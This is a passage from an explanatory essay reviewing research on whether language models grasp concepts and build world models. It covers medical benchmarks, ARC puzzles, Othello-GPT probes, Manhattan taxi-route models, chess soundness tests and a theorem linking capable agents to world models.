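The two columns differ for classification because a model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by answering at random. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and answers the rest at random, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2. The share it answers at random is therefore 1 − k = 2(1 − a), twice its error rate. We would expect a rate of 0.55 from a model that reliably answered 45% of the questions correctly and answered the others at random.

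*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling looks like a way to inflate the numbers. Doubling is a reasonable correction for guessing, but it makes the tasks hard to compare. Classification has the highest reported rate even though models gave wrong answers less often on it than on the other two tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models judge their own examples consistently. A model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate session whether it fit the concept. On a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. The average failure rate, doubled to put it on the same scale, was 0.62.

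The models rank very differently on these two tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second least consistent model on the first test but had the lowest failure rate on the second. o3-mini was the most consistent on the first test and slightly worse than average on the second. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect the rankings to agree more. Results on the second test may depend more on how difficult a model makes its own questions.

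The study also did not measure people's error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that their tasks are too hard with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for a rhyme scheme, but less so for judging whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, where careful readers might well disagree.

### Removing the familiar answer

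Medical exams are a popular test for language models, but a model can do well on one by associating the words of a question with the words of its answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to break such associations by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test set, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. The researchers reasoned that a model that had worked out the original answer from the facts of the case should still be able to rule out the remaining options.

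All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores fell least, were the only two trained to reason at length before answering.

Llama's fall is hard to explain unless the model relied at least partly on familiar answers. But the altered questions are also harder. Instead of finding the option that fits best, one has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. A doctor who would have chosen "reassurance" for a worried patient might hesitate to rule out a harmless follow-up test. No doctors took the altered questions, so we don't know how much of the fall comes from the extra difficulty. The size of DeepSeek-R1's drop is also uncertain because there were only 68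 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

### Answering without the image

A more drastic test removes information that the answer depends on. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, each with a short case description and at least one image, then asked the same questions without the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Random guessing would get 20% of these right.

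| GPT-5's accuracy | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, with all wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the images, GPT-5 did almost twice as well as chance on the 175 questions. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy fell to exactly 20%, so the original sets of options must have given it clues. It may have seen some of these sets in training, since many of the questions are publicly available. When GPT-5 had the images, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.9%, so it evidently used the images as well as the clues.

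Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. The result is also evidence that the model used the images, because otherwise it would have kept choosing the old answers and got almost every altered question wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

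Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found similar problems in newer models. They asked questions such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, without supplying an X-ray. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, averaged over all categories. In medical cases, the invented findings tended to be signs of disease, including heart attacks and melanomas. A person who understood what an X-ray is for would have asked for it. GPT-4o came closer to this in Gu and colleagues' test, where it often refused to answer without the image and so scored only 3.4%.

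Across six test sets, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. This figure is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, so it includes lucky guesses. For example, one set consists of yes-or-no radiology questions, where a model that got 75% right with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random without them.

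Their strongest result doesn't have this weakness. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists, who could see the X-rays, by more than 10% on average. A high score on that test is therefore almost no evidence that a model can interpret X-rays.

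Some of Asadi and colleagues' data show that models do use images, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would get none of the remaining questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 52.3% of the remaining expert medical questions right, and GPT-5.1 got 41.1%. On microscopy questions, the three models scored only 15% to 23%, about what random choice among five options would give.

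### Diagnosing real patients

Hospital records avoid some of these problems, because they offer no list of options and are unlikely to be in the training data. The most prominent recent comparison of a model with physicians on such records is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026). The model was a preview version of OpenAI's o1, and it worked only from written documentation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or close to correct in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

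Memorised questions and answers can't easily explain this result. The model, o1-preview, dates from 2024, and it had to get from one patient's symptoms and history to a disease, which is part of what the checklist calls inference. But the records already contained a good deal of medical thinking, since somebody had decided what to ask, examine and write down. The emergency test also compared the model with only two experienced physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Narang, a correspondent for the Journal of Medical Internet Research, stresses that the results do not suggest AI systems are ready to practise medicine independently and that further prospective trials are needed.

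*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a test of 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer, in which the models had to ask for information one item at a time. On average, they scored 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for weighing the alternatives to their diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68.1%. The low score for alternatives matters here because inferentialists think that knowing what would count against a diagnosis is a large part of having the concept.

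However, the gap may be a little smaller than it looks. Naming one disease and weighing several are different tasks, and strict grading of the second could lower the scores even if the models aren't especially weak at it. Another language model did the grading, after the researchers had checked its accuracy against one haematologist. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that language models' grades often differ from physicians' grades and from each other, unless developers first train the models on examples of physicians' grading.

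### Puzzles with new rules

Medical concepts appear everywhere in the training data, but the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests how well a system picks up something new. The AI researcher François Chollet published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier collection of 480 such puzzles on 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives overall scores on these puzzles of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people.

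By 2025 this gap had closed, at least for puzzles in text form. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. They also asked for the rule behind each answer and checked whether it used the concept the puzzle's designers intended.

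In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave essentially that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour value, and removing the first two. The models receive colours as digits from 0 to 9, which the designers meant only as labels, but Gemini treated them as quantities. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, where the solver had to return the middle colour, Claude's rule was to choose the second smallest of the rarest values, which happened to give the right answer.

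When o3 could run Python programs, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or did not use the intended concept. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people. The models' answers matched their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers.

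The human figure is less certain. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If none of those rules used the intended concept, the human share of unintended rules would rise to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than reported. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models received rows of digits. People given digits might start sorting them too, but nobody has tested this.

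Using an unintended rule also doesn't show that a model lacks the intended concept. Gemini may well be able to tell the top object from the others, even if it found the digits more noticeable. When the models received pictures instead, Beger and colleagues found that accuracy could understate a model's grasp of the rule. With Python available, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%.

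*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how reliably models apply a rule. It uses 1,600 new puzzles and tests each rule on ten grids instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver that always either had the rule or lacked it would score about the same on both measures, so these models must often have had a rule that worked for only some grids or made mistakes in applying the right one. Accuracy also varied widely by concept, with Qwen3.5-27B scoring 83% on "center" and 33% on "count". The models tested were relatively small ones with publicly available weights, not the most capable ones of 2026.

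The most capable models have nearly reached the maximum score on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, so the solver must act in an unfamiliar environment and learn from what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all the environments and that Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring of the leading models, scored 0.50% when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

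On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two scores came from the same model with different harnesses, the software that passes a model information and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses that score for comparisons, and it is the better one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with Opus 5. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps available from earlier steps. This higher score shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with suitable support.

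Either score is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot handle abstractions they have not met before. The environments in the verified test are not public, so a model could not have memorised their solutions, and a system that only repeated familiar patterns would probably have stayed near March's 0.50%. But a score only measures how much of a task the model completed, and different rules can lead to the same successful action. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models had also become too closely fitted to the standard coding of colours as digits in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. To find out which concepts GPT-6 Astra used, researchers would have to change features that should not matter, such as the coding, or ask the model to use the same rule in other ways.

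### Breaking a rule after stating it

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took the second approach and applied the design of the potemkin study to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to:

- write a program that carried out the rule
- judge whether five pairs of grids followed it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
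- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The three models named above solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Each of the five models in the study passed every task on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, but on only 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A solver that passed each task 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The models passed all five somewhat more often than the same calculation predicts from their scores on the separate tasks.

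The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. The model failed at least one task in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five once more, and failed at least once in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Most of the failures would have appeared through repetition alone, which suggests that they come more from applying rules unreliably than from having a definition the model cannot use. The extra 5 percentage points are evidence of a small but real gap between different uses of a rule.

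*PotARCin* also reports that when a model had written a correct program but answered another task wrongly, the program's output matched the model's answer only 21.1% of the time. The paper calls this direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. The figure is low largely because of the set-up, since a correct program must disagree with a wrong answer unless the program also goes wrong on that particular grid. The cases themselves are more telling than the figure, because they show that a model could write working code for a rule and then break the rule in a separate session.

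### People who can define what they cannot apply

People also fail to use concepts they can define. The LessWrong post makes this point against the potemkin study, whose argument requires that anyone who can define a haiku has understood it. A student can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. A poor poet might know the ABAB rhyme scheme, write lines that break it and admit afterwards that they don't rhyme, though Mancoridis and colleagues call GPT-4o's similar answers irreconcilable with anything a person would say. The odd part is that GPT-4o offered its words without checking them first.

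So misapplying a concept one can define is not enough to show that the concept is missing. The pattern of errors is more informative. Suppose a medical student knows the textbook signs of melanoma but misjudges many moles. If she has the concept and lacks practice, she should make more mistakes on moles that experts also find difficult, and fewer when she has more time. When a teacher corrects her on one mole, she should do better on similar ones. If she has misunderstood one of the signs, she will make the same kind of mistake every time, like the person with the 5-8-5 haikus. If she has only memorised the words, her definition won't predict her judgements, which may change with irrelevant details such as the order of the options on the page.

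No single one of these patterns explains all the models' errors. The results from Bedi and colleagues' altered questions, the missing images and the digit codes suggest that models rely on details that should not matter. But GPT-5.4 passed all five *PotARCin* tasks for 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, and only 146 puzzles were in both groups. A solver with a fixed misunderstanding would tend to fail the same puzzles each time, so this variation looks more like the model carelessly applying a rule it can often use. In the potemkin study's self-agreement test, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, were much more consistent than GPT-4o. That fits the idea that models make fewer such mistakes when they can check their work, although Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which don't use extended reasoning, were almost as consistent as the reasoning models.

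A direct comparison would give people and models the same definitions and tasks, repeat the tasks, and then correct one mistake to see whether the correction carries over to new examples. Neither potemkin-style study tested people this way. For *PotARCin*, two or three members of the research team tried the ordinary version of each new puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them solved it. Training data also complicate a comparison, because outsiders usually cannot tell which examples a commercial model has already seen. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

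## Models trained in small worlds with known rules

Some researchers avoid the problem of unknown training data by training a network from scratch on a small artificial world, such as a board game or a street grid. They choose all the training data and know the world's rules, so they can compare what the network has learned with the truth.

They are looking for a world model, an internal representation of how a domain is structured and changes that makes it possible to predict outcomes. The term is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation that captures part of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In a board game, the state is which piece stands on which square, and the dynamics are how each move changes it. A player who understands both can answer "what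 if" questions about positions she has never seen. A world model would therefore provide much of what the checklist calls inference.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because later moves can flip a disc, a list of past moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

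Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. It received codes for the 60 squares on which players can place discs, and nothing about a board, colours or rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its top-ranked move was still illegal just 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data.

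They then used probes to find out whether the network represents the board. After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers, x. The researchers recorded x for many positions, together with the true contents of each square. A probe for one square turns x into three probabilities, for black, white and empty. The simplest kind is linear:

p = softmax(Wx),

where W is a table of weights and softmax converts three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training a probe works like training the tumour detector, except that only W changes, while the network under study stays as it was. The researchers then tested the probe on positions they had held back.

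Linear probes did badly, with error rates that never fell below 20%. Probes with an extra layer did much better.

| Network | Lowest error of linear probes | Lowest error of probes with an extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network. This comparison matters because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from that information by itself. The 1.7% error rate on the trained network must therefore depend on something the network acquired in training.

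Since a network may not use what a probe reads, Li and colleagues also intervened. They changed x until the probe read a slightly different board, for example one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one, and let the network finish its computation. Each small change had the form

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's error measured against the altered board and α sets the size of the step. This is the usual training method applied to the network's activity instead of its weights.

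If the network uses the represented board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Each wrong prediction counts twice, because it also pushes out a legal move, so 0.12 errors means about six wrong predictions per 100 cases. In another 1,000 cases, the altered boards could not occur in any legal game, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change. The network can't have memorised the answers for those boards, because no training game could have included them.

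### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to distinguish squares held by the player about to move, squares held by the opponent, and empty squares. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. Othello-GPT represents a black disc as "mine" on black's turns and as "yours" on white's, so no single direction in its activity stands for black.

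Because the new probes were linear, Nanda and colleagues could change a square by adding one vector to the network's activity. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Their result also shows why a failed probe doesn't prove that a representation is missing, since the researchers may have looked for their own categories instead of the network's.

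Othello-GPT probably combines its representation of the board with simpler rules of thumb, which become more useful as the board fills up. Late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where researchers could first read the complete board, but changing the represented board still changed its predictions in these positions.

Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, and from the regularities in them it built a representation of the thing that produced the lists. This makes it a counterexample to an assumption behind the last step of the tumour argument, that a system trained on statistical regularities can only end up with a collection of correlations. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (*Science*, 2023), Mitchell calls the experiment a fascinating proof of principle, but points out that a humanlike model of Othello would also include the rules,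 support reasoning about strategy and adapt to new variations of the game. For example, a person who has learned Othello could try it on a ten-by-ten board, but Othello-GPT couldn't because it has no codes for the extra squares.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubt that legal next moves and successful probes are enough evidence of a world model. They illustrate the problem with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that contains no information about it and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

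Their own tests use longer sequences. In a town with four two-way streets around a single block, a taxi at the southwest corner can reach the northeast corner by driving north and then east, or east and then north. The same continuations are legal after either route, such as south and then west. The **compression test** checks whether a model allows the same continuations after both routes. A model that accepts "south, west" after one route but rejects it after the other is treating the same corner as two different places.

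The **distinction test** checks for the opposite mistake, treating two different places as the same. Driving north from the start leads to the northwest corner, and driving east leads to the southeast corner. A further move east is legal only from the northwest corner, so a model that accepts it in both cases has confused the two. One move is enough to tell any two corners of this town apart, but many intersections in Manhattan offer the same turns, so the tests there need longer continuations.

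Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed the start, the destination and the turns. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths that imitated traffic, and some from random routes.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe identifies the intersection | Compression test | Distinction test |
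|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with imitated traffic | Almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | Almost 100% |

The last column shows recall, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing. All three models look excellent by the older measures. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But it usually failed to recognise that two routes had led to the same intersection, and it often failed to tell different intersections apart.

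The researchers also tested the models with detours, replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones. Without detours, 99% of the first model's routes were valid. That fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 8% with a 10% chance, and zero with a 50% chance. The training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so at 1% per turn roughly a third of the routes would include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour probably ruined most of the routes that had one. The model trained on random routes did much better, with 97% of its routes valid at a 50% chance of detours and 74% at a 75% chance.

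Training on random data also helped in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two original versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. Expert players and efficient drivers use only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model can predict their behaviour without learning much about the rest.

### Whether the taxi model has a map

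Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a street map from the routes produced by the model trained on random routes. Their map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, it looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the model "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

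Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and came to the opposite conclusion. They could identify almost every intersection in that activity. They then changed the activity to represent a position next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test this way, the model made the correct turn for that position in at least one trial. They also inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the model a legal turn, and checked which other intersections' representations became more active. For 76.6% of the streets, the correct next intersection's activity increased most, and for 93.3% it was among the top five.

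On their account, the model represents the street map well but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small space where their representations overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model makes a turn that would have been legal there. This tends to happen when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the probability of illegal turns fell substantially.

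They also dispute the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, the model represented the correct intersection after both routes every time, including in 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the two routes the same, the score fell from 98% to 17%, though the model still nearly always represented the correct intersection. The test therefore partly measures how hard the remaining journey is.

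This is convincing evidence that the model has a map. The paper's description, "highly faithful", is a little generous, though, because nearly a quarter of the streets failed the stricter version of the street test. The detailed analysis also covers the model trained on random routes, so it doesn't show that the models trained on shortest routes, which did far worse on both tests, have a good map too.

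The two imaginary scientists from the discussion of understanding would still disagree about the taxi model. Dr Decode, who cares what is inside a program, could now say that it has a map of Manhattan. Dr Benchmark could answer that a driver who gets lost after a few detours doesn't know the city well, whatever map is in her head. Other researchers have reduced the failures by changing how such models learn. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains from more layers. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports more legal routes and greater robustness from training a model to predict several steps ahead while keeping its internal states close to the true path.

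### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A world model can also be incomplete because it stops at a pattern and misses the cause. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The same law applies to falling apples and the tides, about which Kepler's ellipses tell us nothing.

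In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network makes this step. They trained a model to predict planetary orbits, then adapted it to predict forces using a small amount of data. They reasoned that a little data fits many different rules, so how a model extrapolates from it reveals the model's assumptions. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples of forces to predict the others correctly.

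The model predicted orbits very accurately, but its force predictions did not follow Newton's law. The formulas that best fit them were unlike the law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that investigates the reasons, reports that gravitational forces failed to emerge in the model even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

The result shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the cause that connects one set of facts with another. The model may still have learned something about planets, since its training task only required it to predict positions, and Kepler did that well without a theory of gravity. But knowing the cause helps in new situations. A doctor who knows only that a certain cancer usually spreads to the liver can predict its usual course, but she will have less idea what to expect after surgery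 that changes the blood supply.

### Looking for illegal moves in chess

The taxi model failed in rare situations. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such situations in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. Even a long list of correct answers can't prove that a model is sound, because a single counterexample would prove it unsound.

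Researchers trained 24 chess models on games by people, games by chess engines and games of random moves. On ordinary test games, the models with large training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. An opponent program then played white against each model, making only legal moves. Its most effective strategy was to choose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

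None of the 24 models was sound. One model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent. When white instead played the legal moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, the model made an illegal move in only 17% of the games.

A model trained on 16 million human games looked more reliable at first, because the opponent succeeded in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings. After 60 random opening moves, the opponent succeeded in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this model had mostly stayed in familiar positions and had not learned the abstract rules of chess. Many models also became extremely unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess do not change at that point, so a model that relied only on the position on the board should not have failed there.

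The probes gave a different result from those in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity tried, with limited success, to force errors by choosing moves that confused the probe's reading of the board. When this did lead to an illegal move, the probe's reading usually showed that the move was illegal, at least in models trained on large datasets. The models seemed not to use this information to avoid the mistake. The study concludes that the represented board has no causal role in most of the models.

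That conclusion is less secure than the finding that the models are unsound. The probes read only the last layer, by which point a model may already have used the board to choose its move. Balogh and Jelasity measured whether the board and the next move depended on the same parts of that layer's activity. They did not edit the represented board to see whether the predicted moves changed, which Li and colleagues did in Othello. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because the researchers examined different layers and used different tests.

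### Predicting what happens next in words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used larger models, already trained on ordinary text, to simulate small worlds described in words. The model receives the events so far and an action, such as opening a drawer, and must predict the description of what happens next. The first two columns of figures in the table below show how often the prediction matched exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given three examples first, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was trained on tens of thousands of recorded episodes.

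| World | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency of longer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure game | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

To measure consistency, the researchers had several AI agents carry out tasks inside Qwen's simulation, then repeated the same actions in the original environment. They divided the success rate of those repeated actions by the agents' success rate when working in the original environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the agents did equally well when they planned in the simulation. The ratio was slightly below 1 for household tasks and about two thirds for the online shop, where the simulation had to invent search results.

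These figures show that a language model can learn the dynamics of a simple world well enough for another system to plan with. The study tested the model's predictions, not its internal representations, so it does not show how the model does this. In the household and science simulations, the model also had an advantage that is rare in real life, because it received a full description of the world at the start, including things the agent could not see.

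### A theorem about agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that we could recover the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes that the environment moves from one state to the next with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agent's action. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same state and goal. Finally, it assumes that for every goal in a large set, including ones that take many steps, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. A smaller δ means the agent must come closer to the best possible performance.

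The main idea of the proof is that a capable agent must be able to tell which of two events is more likely. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability p. We don't know p, but we can offer the robot a choice of two goals for the next N pushes: either the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If we repeat the offer with larger and larger values of k, a good agent will eventually switch from the second goal to the first. It should switch when k is close to Np, so k/N is an estimate of p. For an agent that meets the conditions, the error is at most

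|k/N − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

If p is 0.3, N is 100 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth. With 10,000 pushes, it is within 0.005. The more complicated the goals an agent can handle, and the better it does on them, the more accurately we can infer from its choices how its world works.

Agents whose goals take only one step are exempt, because they only have to pick the action most likely to succeed immediately. If the left door opens 90% of the time and the right door 20%, the robot should push the left one. It should do the same if the figures are 60% and 50%, so we can't tell from its choice which figures are correct. A tumour detector gives one answer per scan and has no further steps to plan, so it could be perfect at its task without any model of how tumours grow or respond to treatment.

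*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to worlds they see only in part. It also describes how recovery can fail when every state looks the same to the agent. The best behaviour may then not depend on the probabilities, in which case it cannot reveal them. Similarly, if two diseases had identical symptoms and always called for the same treatment, a doctor's prescriptions would not show which disease the doctor thought more likely.

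Before concluding that advanced language models must have world models, somebody would have to show that they meet the theorem's conditions. Models that a clever opponent can easily lead into illegal moves do not meet them for chess. The theorem also concerns what information we could recover from an agent's choices, not how the agent stores that information. A gigantic table listing the best choice for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, but Dr Decode would hardly say that the table understood anything. Even so, the theorem connects two kinds of evidence that often seem to compete. Unlike success on one-step tests, success at enough long and varied tasks can show, from behaviour alone, that a system has information about the dynamics of its world.

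### From board games to medicine

Mitchell sees a very large gap between Othello and the claim that ChatGPT has learned a model of the real world. Medicine differs from Othello in specific ways that call for caution. A complete list of moves determines the Othello board, but no set of hospital notes determines what is happening in a patient's body, and two patients with the same notes may have different outcomes. The rules of Othello are also few and fixed, while many of the processes that make a cancer spread are still unknown.

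The data also differ, which may matter even more. The networks that learned most about the structure of Othello and Manhattan trained on random moves, which explore everything the rules allow. Medical records, like championship games, reflect experts' choices. Doctors treat most dangerous cancers as soon as they find them, so the records contain comparatively little information about what happens without treatment. Assigning treatments at random regardless of the risk would supply the missing cases, but it would be unethical.

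However, a language model can also learn from explanations, whereas Othello-GPT had to work out everything from the moves. Textbooks state many of the rules of medicine outright, explain why they hold, and describe what would happen without treatment. A model that can learn from explanations may need far fewer examples, although it may also learn to repeat the explanations without using them.

To find out which of these has happened, researchers would have to look inside language models as they have looked inside Othello-GPT. They would have no complete board to check their findings against, but they can choose a small piece of medical knowledge, such as the difference between a benign and a malignant tumour. They can then look for a representation of it and test whether changing that representation changes the model's conclusions about how the tumour will develop.

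## Inspecting and altering what language models represent

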